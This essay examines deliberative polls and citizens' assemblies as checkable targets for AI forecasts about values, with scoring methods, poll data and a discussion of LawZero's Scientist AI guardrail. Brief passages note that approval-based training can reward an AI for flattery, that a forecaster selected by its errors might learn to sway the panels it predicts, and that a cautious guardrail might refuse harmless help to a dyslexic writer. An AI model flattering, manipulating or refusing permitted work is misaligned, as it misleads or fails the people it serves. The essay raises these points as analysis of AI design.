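# Forecasting the verdicts of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as checkable stand-ins for answers about values

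## What do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies decide, and how?

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are two ways of finding out what ordinary people conclude about a public question after studying and discussing it. Organisers pick the participants by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. The participants then receive information, question experts and discuss the matter with strangers, many of whom disagree with them. A deliberative poll ends with a second survey, whose results are reported as percentages, while a citizens' assembly ends with a report of recommendations that its members wrote and voted on.

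Governments mostly use deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies for advice. A newer idea, not yet an established practice, is to use them to check artificial intelligence. There is no agreed test for marking an AI's answer to a question such as whether a country ought to tax meat, but someone can check its prediction of what a well-informed random group would say about the tax by convening the group. Whether this could work depends first on what these groups produce, since that is what the AI would have to predict. Here, "panel" means either kind of group, and a panel's "verdict" is whatever it finally reports, whether a vote, a recommendation, or a share of opinion after deliberation.

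### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, came up with deliberative polling in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. Organisers survey a random sample of the population on the issue to get a baseline. They then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them briefing materials meant to present the competing positions fairly. The materials are public, so outsiders can check them for bias. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and prepare questions for experts and politicians from opposing sides. The groups don't have to reach agreement. After putting their questions to the experts and politicians, participants answer the original questionnaire again.

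Some polls add a control group, a second random sample that answers both surveys but does not deliberate. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of that month's news. America in One Room: Climate and Energy, an American poll held online in 2021, had 962 people deliberating in 104 small groups and another 661 in the control group. Its survey had 72 policy questions. The poll was unusually large, as weekend samples more often range from about 200 people to somewhat over 400.

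A deliberative poll produces a before-and-after percentage for each question. At a London poll in January 2010, support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% in the first survey to 51% in the last, while support for a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% to 45%. Each question keeps the same wording throughout, so a forecaster (the AI system or statistical model that makes the prediction) can be given the exact question in advance, and its prediction can be compared with a single number afterwards.

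In Stanford University's list of results for a 2011 poll in South Korea, agreement that unification with the North is "unnecessary" rises from 72% to 91%. The label is probably a slip for "necessary", since the share who think unification would benefit the South also rises, from 48% to 73%. If so, anyone scoring forecasts against the list would mark a correct forecast on this question wrong.

### An estimate of something hypothetical

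Fishkin designed the second survey to learn "what the people would think under transparently good conditions", rather than what they think now. His mid-2000s essay *Deliberative polling* lists four faults in the opinions that ordinary polls report. Most people know little about most issues, and reasonably so, since one vote among millions has almost no effect; the economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance". Many answers are made up on the spot. When researchers asked Americans about the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", people gave opinions on it. People also get their news and conversation mainly from those they already agree with, and politicians have good reasons to mislead them. The briefings, mixed groups and rival experts are meant to counter these faults.

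A deliberative poll estimates what the whole population would think after a weekend of deliberation. Nobody can observe that opinion directly because the whole population never goes through the weekend. Instead, the poll puts a few hundred people through one event and treats their answers as an estimate. University of Houston's *Deliberative Polling* describes the results as "hypothetical representations" of a better-informed public opinion. The estimate can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or because the conditions were poor, for instance if the briefing was biased or a few people did most of the talking.

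An AI that predicts the result of a deliberative poll is therefore predicting an estimate of what the country would have thought if it had deliberated. We can check the prediction against a real panel's result, but we can't directly check whether that result matches what the country would have thought.

Fishkin also separates factual questions, such as what an ox weighs or who will win an election, from questions of "collective political will", such as who should win. He built the deliberative poll for questions of political will, but how such a poll will come out is a factual question.

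### The citizens' assembly

OECD's *Innovative citizen participation and new democratic institutions* describes citizens' assemblies and similar processes, in which a cross-section of society meets for at least one full day to learn, deliberate and develop collective recommendations. Assemblies usually take much longer. In a recent example, ministers asked the Dutch national citizens' assembly on climate how people in the Netherlands could eat, use goods and travel in ways that are better for the climate. The assembly reported on 1 December 2025.

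The assembly chose its members by a lottery in two stages. According to Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat's *Advies*, the assembly's own report, 70,000 people received an invitation in November 2024 and 4,071 applied, fewer than 6%. Because people who volunteer for seven weekends of climate policy are unlikely to be typical, organisers stratify the second draw, choosing members who together match the population on a list of characteristics. The 175 people drawn closely resembled the country in sex, age, education and province. They also resembled it in their views on climate policy, with each of four opinion groups within two percentage points of its national share. Stratification cannot correct for traits that are not on the list, such as how much people enjoy meetings.

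In the learning phase the members heard experts, read reports and visited companies. Researchers who evaluated the assembly found that members had a fair amount of control over which experts and information they consulted; *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*, a paper from the Dutch interior ministry, summarises their first results. This control makes the verdict harder to forecast, because nobody knows at the start what the members will end up reading, whereas the organisers of a deliberative poll settle the briefing beforehand and an AI can read it.

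Members then deliberated and drafted proposals at the same time. They divided the themes among themselves, so each member worked on only some of them. For each proposal, they wrote down what they wanted to achieve, why it mattered, what had to happen and what the difficulties were. Between the fifth and sixth meetings, the research firm CE Delft made a quick estimate of how the drafts would affect emissions and the economy, which members could use when they voted.

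The assembly's members voted on 23 recommendations at the sixth meeting, in June 2025. They voted openly, standing in a circle and stepping forward or back. The report combines two grades of yes and two grades of no into one percentage for each recommendation. The assembly had set its own threshold of 75%. Thirteen recommendations cleared it, with between 80% and 97% in favour. The report lists the other ten, which got between 56% and 74%, as "not adopted". The one that reached 74%, on sharing goods that people seldom use, failed by three votes at most in a group of this size. All 23 would have passed under a simple majority rule, and only eight under an 85% rule. A forecaster that knew exactly how every member would vote would still get verdicts wrong if it used the wrong threshold.

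*Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei, 2025), a letter from the climate minister, confirms that the cabinet had promised a reasoned reply within six months and that parliament had promised a debate. Neither had promised to do what the assembly recommended. Whether a panel's verdict morally binds anyone is a separate question.

### Predicting percentages and predicting texts

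An assembly's output is much harder to forecast than a poll's, because its members write it. The Dutch assembly voted on, among other things, a plan to put all ministers in one building (71%, not adopted) and a pair of icons for food packaging, a red hand with an eye for strict expiry dates and a green hand with a nose for food that shoppers should smell before they throw it out. A forecaster asked in January 2025 what the assembly would recommend might well have predicted something about food waste, but is very unlikely to have predicted these icons. Somebody would then have to judge whether a forecast of "clearer date labels" counts as a hit, and two careful judges could disagree. The breadth of the ministers' question made this worse, and the evaluators thought it was too broad for the members as well, according to Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties.

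Once the members had settled the wording, only the vote remained, and forecasting a vote on a known text is much like forecasting a poll. But most of the deliberation was over by then, so a forecast made at that point is a weaker test of whether the AI can tell where informed discussion will lead.

A single vote can also cover several proposals. To reply to the thirteen adopted recommendations in May 2026, the cabinet had to split them into 82 separate proposals, of which it accepted 41, rejected 23 and left 18 for later (Dutch government, *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies*, 2026). The food-waste recommendation alone contained seven. The cabinet accepted three, put off three and rejected one, the appointment of a special commissioner. Because the 97% vote was for the whole package, it doesn't show how many members would have backed the commissioner alone, and an AI would learn rather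 little from it about each part.

The verdicts that a forecaster might have to predict run from easy to settle to quite hard:

| Type of verdict | Example | What settles the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion share on a fixed question | 51% for voting at 16 (London, 2010) | The published percentage |
| Majority on a fixed question | Yes, on the same question | Whether the share exceeds 50% |
| Vote share on a drafted recommendation | 56% for a "climate bonus", a levy on polluting luxuries paid out to all adults (Netherlands, 2025) | The count, once the wording is final |
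| Adoption under a threshold | Climate bonus not adopted | The count and the threshold |
| Content of the recommendations | All ministers in one building | A judge's opinion on whether prediction and text match |

### How many panels there have been

Organisers have held more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, by Stanford University's count. For deliberative processes more broadly, the OECD's *Innovative public participation* gives 733 cases in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. The two totals can't be added because the OECD's includes some deliberative polls. Within its member countries, the OECD found 716 cases with more than 80,000 participants in total, or a little over 110 per case; the busiest year was 2021, with 62 cases, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*. The practice has not declined since. In Germany alone, organisers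 launched or completed 58 panels in 2025, according to a count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie reported in *2025 review* (2026).

Few of these look like the Dutch assembly. In *Key trends*, an OECD chapter with data up to October 2019, Česnulaitytė counted only six citizens' assemblies among 282 processes in member countries. The most common format was the citizens' jury, a smaller body that averaged 34 members and met for about four days. Cost is one likely reason, since an average assembly cost about €1.8 million and an average jury about €67,000. Of the cases from 2021 to 2023, 70% were still at local or regional level. An AI trained on the historical record would therefore learn from many cases about town planning and local environmental policy, and from few national panels on questions that divide people by their values.

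### Scoring a forecast

A good forecaster will often be unsure and should give probabilities, so we need a way to score a probability when the outcome is yes or no.

Calibration is one measure of how good a forecaster is. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Assessing this takes many forecasts, so a single panel vote cannot establish it. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless, because it may not distinguish the recommendations that will pass from those that won't. Thirteen of the 23 Dutch recommendations passed, so a forecaster that gave every one of them a 57% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated on that set.

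The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, detects this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who had seen the final Dutch drafts might have given the food-waste recommendation a 90% chance of adoption, the sharing of goods 60% and the climate bonus 20%. The first passed and the other two failed, so the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is about 0.14. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and the forecaster that said 57% for all 23 recommendations would have scored only slightly better, at about 0.246.

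The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an outcome is 70% likely and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If the errors were not squared, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so an AI trained on that version would learn to sound certain about close votes.

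## Why ask an AI what a panel would decide instead of what is right?

The Brier score needs an outcome, which a moral question does not supply. The case for having an AI forecast panels instead runs in four steps:

1. Nobody can score an answer to a normative question, meaning a question about what is good, right or permissible.
2. "A panel convened under protocol P would vote for X" is a factual claim, which people can check by convening the panel.
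3. Developers can therefore train an AI to forecast such votes, and test how well it does.
4. People can then use the forecasts in place of answers about values.

Step 1 is the empirical claim that people who disagree about values share no test that would settle the matter. It leaves open whether there are moral truths. Someone who believes that torture is wrong as a matter of fact can still agree that no observation would convince a person who denies it. The scores AI companies already give to answers to moral questions don't provide a shared test. People rate the answers, and training rewards the AI for the ones they like, so the scores measure approval, which an AI can win by flattery. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI safety, mentions flattery as one of the milder results of this kind of training.

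Step 2 is a matter of logic, as long as P is detailed enough for any two people to read the result the same way. If the panel never meets, the forecast is about what would have happened, and nobody can check it. People then have to judge whether to trust it by the AI's record with panels that did meet.

Step 3 follows only partly from step 2. If a vote is a fact, then a forecast of it can be scored. But whether any AI can score well is an empirical question, and the answer could be no. If two panels often disagreed on the same question, even the best possible forecaster would do little better than guess.

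Step 4 is a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the other three. We can't infer whether something is permissible from the fact that a panel would very probably approve of it, unless we add a premise such as "the approval of a well-informed random group is a good reason to treat something as acceptable". Some people reject any such premise. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), for instance, argues that an AI able to predict an election with certainty still could not replace the election, and a passage quoted in *Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis* rejects using predicted votes in place of human participants.

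### The gap in Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design for an AI that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own, illustrates the need for checkable stand-ins for answers about values. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is developing it at LawZero. Its central component is a predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail that blocks outputs likely to cause harm.

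*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail would work. Designers describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

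The predictor can estimate how likely H is, but it cannot determine what H should be. Bengio and colleagues write that humans should make this choice, and that whether designers have chosen well is "an important and very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here". In one of their examples, H is the concentration of resources in a single actor beyond some threshold, and in another it is severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users of a chatbot. Somebody still has to pick the threshold and N, and decide what counts as severe.

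The acceptable level of risk is a value judgment too. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that society should decide how much risk to take for each kind of harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) similarly says that safety thresholds are legitimate only if suitable institutions or processes set them, and it lists inclusive deliberation as one option.

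More mathematics would not remove the choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two families of formal definitions of harm. On a causal account, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of the harm. On a counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a scam link, and the user would have fallen for the same link in an email an hour later. The chatbot harmed the user on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. LawZero's guardrail is closer to the counterfactual account, since it compares releasing an answer with withholding it.

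Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he gets around the lack of a formula by letting the predictor work with ordinary language. If a description of harm could mean several things, the predictor becomes less certain, and the guardrail will probably refuse the request. This approach is sensible for vague words but handles disagreement about values badly. If H includes "deceiving someone", a cautious guardrail might refuse to help a dyslexic man write to his sister, and people disagree about whether it should.

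### Why a vote fits the design

Scientist AI's training data separates "someone claimed x" from "x". Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as what Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "Red is the best color" is not a valid statement in this system, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is. "Torture is wrong" would go in as "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'", which is either true or false whatever theory of ethics one holds.

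When someone makes a claim, the system must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. Other evidence can outweigh any number of posts claiming that the Earth is flat, but it is much less clear what other evidence would bear on whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore guarantee accuracy only for claims that have a determinate truth value, and do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth.

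A panel's vote is an observable event, so it fits this format. "On 13 June 2027, 232 of the 400 participants agreed" is a fact about what people said, whether or not the view they agreed with is correct. The predictor takes queries of the form "how likely is y, given x?" Here x would be "organisers convene a panel under protocol P" and y would be "more than half of the participants agree". Step 4 of the argument goes from "the panel approved of a proposal" to acting as if the proposal were acceptable. The data format is meant to stop the AI from taking steps like this on its own, so people would have to take this one openly.

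Using panel forecasts to help define H would extend LawZero's design. Bengio and colleagues call for a human decision, which forecasts could inform. The extension would conflict with the rest of the design in at least three places.

The safety theorem treats H as fixed in advance. It is reassuring because a predictor would have to make many errors in the same direction to be dangerous. But if the predictor's own forecasts determined H, one bad forecast could remove a whole class of harms from the definition. Designers could avoid this by treating forecasts as advice, checking some against real panels, and then fixing H themselves. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reports a broader objection that AI oracles of this kind already presuppose some success in aligning AI with human values.

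LawZero's rules also limit what developers may do with the results. Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, and Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions by their errors after deployment. Choosing that way could favor a version that sways the panels whose votes it forecasts. Developers could add new verdicts to the data for the next training run as ordinary records, but they could not deploy several versions, hold ten panels and keep the version with the smallest errors.

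The last problem is that the public might not be allowed to ask for panel forecasts. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a safe public version might bar questions about how agents would behave, because someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Asking for a panel forecast means asking how several hundred agents would behave, so either the rule would need an exception or only the operators could ask for such forecasts.

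### From a moral question to a forecast

Take the question "May a chatbot help write messages to someone who does not know an AI is involved?" It is too loose to forecast. "May" could refer to the law, to a company's rules or to good manners. "Help" could mean fixing the spelling or writing the whole thing, and the recipient could be a grieving friend or a landlord. One way to pin it down is a deliberative poll with these terms:

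| What to fix | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in Great Britain |
| Sample | 400 people, drawn at random and balanced by age, sex, region, education and how often they use chatbots |
| Process | One weekend of moderated small groups, with two sessions for questioning experts |
| Briefing | A 20-page document that the organisers publish on 3 May 2027 and do not change afterwards. It defines "help" as suggesting or writing any part of the text |
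| Wording | "The law should allow a chatbot to help someone write a personal message even if nobody tells the recipient that an AI was involved." Five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", plus "don't know" |
| Date | 12–13 June 2027, with the final survey on the Sunday afternoon |
| Threshold | Yes if more than 50% of those who complete the final survey choose "agree" or "strongly agree". "Don't know" counts as not agreeing |
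| Cancellation | No score if fewer than 300 people complete the final survey |

In the briefing, people who favour disclosure might say that a recipient who learns the truth later will feel cheated, and that a condolence letter matters partly because the sender took the trouble to write it. Opponents might point out that nobody discloses using a spell-checker or getting help from a friend, and that a disclosure rule would force people with dyslexia to reveal their dyslexia in every message.

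The forecaster then gets the whole table and the briefing, and states the probability that the answer will be yes. Suppose it says 70%, and 58% of participants end up agreeing. The outcome is yes, and the squared error is 0.09. The 70% is the forecaster's confidence that there will be a majority, while the 58% is the size of that majority. Neither is the probability that undisclosed help is morally acceptable, although a careless writer could easily present the 70% that way.

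Even the sample size affects the right forecast. If 53% of all British adults would agree after such a weekend, a random sample of 400 would produce a majority nearly nine times in ten, and a sample of 100 only about seven times in ten. Even a forecaster that knew the true figure should give a different probability for each sample size.

### A second protocol, a second question

A citizens' assembly would be an equally reasonable choice. Suppose 100 people, drawn from the same population, meet over four weekends and write their own recommendations, which need 75% support to pass, as in the Dutch climate assembly.

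Suppose that under both protocols, 60% end up in favor of allowing undisclosed help and 40% in favor of requiring disclosure. The poll's verdict is yes. The assembly's verdict depends on what its members put to the vote. Neither a recommendation to allow undisclosed help nor one to require disclosure would reach the 75% needed to pass, so the assembly would recommend nothing and the existing rules would stay in place. But the members might also write a compromise that the poll never offered, such as requiring disclosure only when the AI wrote most of the message, and this could well pass.

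An AI could therefore give a 90% chance of a yes from the poll and a 10% chance that the assembly adopts the same sentence, and be right about both. The question "What would an informed public decide?" has no single answer until someone specifies the protocol.

Groups working on rules for AI have already used quite different protocols. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports that one exercise left two contested statements out of a public "constitution" for an AI because there was no consensus on either. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a process in which GPT-4 turned points of consensus from large AI-assisted dialogues into policy clauses. Experts and the public then refined the clauses before a final vote. An AI forecasting that vote from the start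 would also have to predict what GPT-4 would write.

Choosing a protocol is partly a moral decision. For example, a poll of adults leaves out teenagers, who send many messages, and a 75% threshold protects the existing rule. The people who run the scheme still make value judgments, but they do so when they write the protocol, which they can do in public and before anyone knows how a particular question will come out. They can also ask for forecasts under several protocols. The choice of protocol matters little for a question if the forecasts agree, but anyone relying on just one forecast should know if they differ.

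### Other things an AI could predict

A developer who wants a checkable stand-in for answers about values has three main alternatives to a panel: a current opinion survey, the judgment of a single trusted adviser, and idealised reflection, meaning what people would conclude with unlimited time and information.

| Target | What settles a forecast | How long it takes | Can someone repeat it afresh? |
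|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | The published share | Days | Yes, with a new sample |
| Single adviser | The adviser's answer | Minutes to weeks | Hardly, since the adviser remembers the first answer |
| Panel | The vote or final survey | Months | Yes, at considerable cost |
| Idealised reflection | Nothing | Never | No |

The survey is by far the easiest to check. A developer can put hundreds of questions to the public for far less than a citizens' assembly costs, and can build a long record of correct and incorrect predictions within weeks. But the survey is less relevant, because many people answering the chatbot question will never have thought about a dyslexic sender, and an AI could predict their answers perfectly without being able to predict what they would say after meeting one. A commentary included in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) makes the related objection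 that a poll treated as the "will of humanity" would lack "the richness and context of a deliberative and democratic process".

A single adviser can supply hundreds of carefully considered judgments, enough to learn fairly quickly whether an AI predicts that person well. In 2018 researchers tried to train models to predict the judgments people reach after slow thought, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed checking an AI against a human overseer's judgment on a random sample of its decisions.

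The weakness of forecasting an adviser's verdict is that someone has to choose the adviser. A company that wanted permission for undisclosed ghostwriting could look for an ethicist who favours it, and the AI might then forecast that ethicist's verdicts very accurately. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts taking an AI's principles from normative theories, which gives the decision to experts, with asking everyone affected. Choosing a panel by lottery makes it much harder for the organiser to select members who will give the answer they want, though it doesn't make the panel wise.

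Idealised reflection comes closest to what many people mean by the right answer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel recommends looking at principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, as well as principles they affirm democratically. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because our whole society may be making serious moral errors. Surveys, advisers and panels all carry that risk, because they all rely on the views of people living now. An AI that forecast idealised reflection might avoid it, but nobody could tell, because the reflection never happens. If one AI predicted that ideal reflectors would permit undisclosed ghostwriting and another predicted that they would forbid it, no event could show which was correct.

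A panel reaches an actual verdict, but its members have only a weekend or several and a decent briefing, rather than the ideal of unlimited time and information. Organisers could test how much this affects the verdict by giving similar groups one, four or eight weekends. If the verdicts stopped changing after the fourth weekend, this would be some evidence about where longer reflection would lead, though the groups could still all share the blind spots of their time.

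## How much does deliberation change opinions, and could the change have been predicted?

Anyone can forecast a deliberative poll without AI by assuming that the final survey will match the first. This no-change baseline needs no extra data, because organisers already run the first survey. An AI that can't beat it has shown no ability to predict the effects of deliberation. How hard the baseline is to beat depends on how far opinions move and whether they move in a pattern that a forecaster could learn.

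Some of the best figures come from America in One Room, a series of deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs with Helena, an organisation that sets up projects on large social problems.

### Four American polls

The first poll in the series brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. According to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), participants sat in groups of about 13 and rated every proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. Opinions in the control group of 844 people barely changed, so news from that month can't explain the changes in Dallas.

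Some opinions changed a lot across the whole sample, according to Helena's *America in One Room*, the organisers' summary. Support for "baby bonds", which would give every newborn a government-funded bond that matures when the child turns 18, fell from 43% to 13%. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 47% to 74%. Other opinions hardly changed. For example, support for covering the college tuition of students who could not afford it went from 47% to 43%.

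Three later polls used the same format on other topics or with other voters. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and other members of the team, covers the 2021 climate poll. *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023), a press release from NORC, the research organisation that recruited the participants, covers a poll on voting rules. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) covers a poll of Pennsylvania voters.

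| Poll | Deliberators | Control group | Proposals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, September 2019 | 526 | 844 | 47 | Baby bonds: 43% to 13% |
| Climate and energy, online, 2021 | 962 | 661 | 72 | 66 of the 72 changed significantly |
| Democratic reform, online, June 2023 | Nearly 600 | Yes | 76 | Online voter registration: 45% to 65% |
| Pennsylvania, June 2025 | 175 | 502 | Several dozen | Military support for Taiwan if China invades: 35% to 69% |

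The 66 significant changes out of 72 don't show that the no-change baseline forecasts badly, because "significantly" only means that a change was larger than chance would usually produce. In a sample of 962, even a small average change can meet that standard. If individual answers on the 0–10 scale change by amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, an average shift of only 0.2 points would be significant, but a forecaster who predicted no change would be only slightly wrong. For scoring forecasts, the size of the shifts matters more than the number of significant ones.

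### How good is the no-change baseline?

Helena gives before-and-after figures for 23 of the 47 Dallas proposals, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab gives them for 32 of the Pennsylvania proposals, including six whose figures barely changed or didn't change at all. These 55 items are enough to score the baseline. It probably scores worse on them than it would on the full set of proposals, especially for Dallas, because organisers like to put striking changes in a summary.

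| | Dallas, 2019 | Pennsylvania, 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| Average shift, ignoring direction | 12.3 points | 10.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Items that crossed 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Crossings among items that started within 10 points of 50% | 3 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 23 |
| Crossings among items that started further away | 0 of 11 | 2 of 21 | 2 of 32 |

The baseline, which assumes that the weekend made no difference, predicts percentages poorly. It misses by 11 points on average, which leaves an AI plenty of room to do better. But the baseline correctly predicts which side has the majority on 46 of the 55 items, or 84%, so an AI that called 80% of majorities correctly would have done worse.

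A forecaster who was certain that every majority would survive would have had a Brier score of 0.164, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Nearly all the crossings happened on questions that started out close, so giving the majority a 70% chance of surviving on those questions and a 94% chance on the rest improves the score to about 0.123. This rule would probably do slightly worse on new items, because the two percentages come from these same ones. But it requires no knowledge of politics, and an AI should have to beat it.

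To predict the change, a forecaster needs to know which way opinions will move, and simple rules for this soon fail. In Dallas, opinion moved further in the direction it already leaned on 19 of the 23 items, so popular proposals gained support and unpopular ones lost it. But this rule held for only 13 of the 26 Pennsylvania items that moved, which is no better than chance.

Another rule is that Republicans and Democrats will end up closer together. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the Dallas proposals as extremely polarised, and the parties moved closer on 22 of them. It was mostly Republicans who moved on immigration, where their support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%, and mostly Democrats who moved on the economy, where their support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%. So a forecaster who knew only that the parties would converge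 could not tell whether overall support would rise or fall.

An AI could also learn from earlier polls on the same subject. Five proposals appeared in similar form in Dallas and Pennsylvania: baby bonds, fewer refugees, more visas for low-skilled workers, more visas for highly skilled workers, and protection for people brought to the country illegally as children. Support for three of them moved in the same direction in both polls. But predicting Pennsylvania's final results by adding the Dallas shifts to its first survey gives an average error of 10 points, compared with 9.4 for assuming no change. Support for cutting refugee numbers, for example, fell by 15 points in Dallas and stayed at about 43% in Pennsylvania. Copying the results of past polls is clearly not enough, but this comparison hardly shows that they are useless, since it covers only five proposals and a different electorate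 six years later.

### People move more than averages do

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, and after deliberation they rate it 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively. The average is still 5 and the spread is the same, but the strongest supporter is now the strongest opponent. If everyone had instead gone up by one point, the average would have changed but the order of the four people would not.

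Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order before and after − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The value of τ is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it is completely reversed, as in the example of the four people, and about 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first.

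Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about behaviour in virtual worlds and had 6,342 deliberators in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about generative AI and had 1,529 deliberators in four countries. Both had large control groups, which are essential because people asked the same question twice often give different answers for no particular reason.

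| | Median τ, deliberators | Median τ, controls | Questions on which deliberators had the lower τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 poll | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023 poll | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

Deliberation therefore increased mixing almost everywhere, but modestly. A τ of 0.296 means that about 65% of pairs kept their order, and 0.248 means that about 62% did. There was nearly as much mixing among people who had not deliberated. An AI that tried to predict each participant's final answer would spend much of its effort on what is probably noise. Predicting the panel's average is easier because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

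These results also suggest that deliberation doesn't reliably bring people's opinions closer together. In the 2022 control group, the variance of opinions (a measure of how spread out they are) fell on 69 of 71 questions, but among deliberators it rose on 28. In the 2023 poll it rose on only four of 44, so whether people converge seems to depend on the topic. The spread matters for an assembly with a high threshold, because near-unanimity and a deep split can produce the same average rating.

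People with no opinion are easier to predict, because deliberation usually gives them one. Among deliberators in the 2022 poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%. In a 2021 poll with 38 American colleges, it fell from 14.0% to 3.2%. If the people who formed an opinion in the 2021 poll had split evenly, support would have risen by about five points without anyone changing sides. The previous section's invented poll on undisclosed chatbot help counts "don't know" as not agreeing, so a forecaster should expect the share agreeing to rise somewhat for this reason alone.

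### Why people change their minds

If information causes the changes in opinion, an AI could read the briefing and work out what people will learn from it. If other participants' arguments cause them, it has to predict the conversation. If people mostly give in to social pressure, knowing what the majority thought at the start may be enough. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, weighed the influence of small groups against gains in information in the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994.

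Participants do learn, but information alone seems to have little effect on their opinions. In Dallas, the share of correct answers to seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, compared with a rise of one point in the control group, according to Helena. Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers separated the parts of a deliberative poll, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. On-site deliberation did produce a net change in attitudes in an experiment summarised by J-PAL, a research centre. Researchers randomly assigned groups to discuss either an airport or revenue sharing first, then surveyed everyone before they switched topics.

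Knowing all the arguments isn't enough to predict how people will weigh them. In Pennsylvania, participants considered two proposals for attracting skilled workers from abroad: more visas for highly skilled workers, and automatic green cards for vetted foreign graduates of American universities. In both cases they weighed the need for skilled workers against competition for American jobs. Support for the visas stayed at about 56%, while support for the green cards fell from 41% to 30%. The summary's explanations are plausible in hindsight, but a forecaster who read only the two lists of arguments could easily have predicted the opposite.

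*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analysed the discussions in an online deliberative poll from January 2004. The analysis covered 264 participants in 15 groups, who talked by voice in five one-hour sessions. Software and human coders recorded who addressed whom and how well the speaker justified each point. Remarks aimed at a particular person contained some justification about 89% of the time, compared with 69% for remarks to the whole group.

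Westwood then counted the justified arguments that each participant received from more liberal and more conservative peers. On all four issues (Iraq, farm and industry subsidies, free trade, and protectionism), each argument from a more liberal peer was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative peers were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction, except on protectionism, where there was no clear effect. Gains in knowledge did not significantly predict opinion change on any of the four issues.

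Arguments may have less effect than they appear to. Someone whose first answer is very conservative will mostly have peers who are more liberal, and so will tend to hear more liberal arguments. But if the first answer was partly a mistake, the second will probably be more liberal regardless of what anyone says. Westwood's model controls for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for the direction, so it can't fully rule this out.

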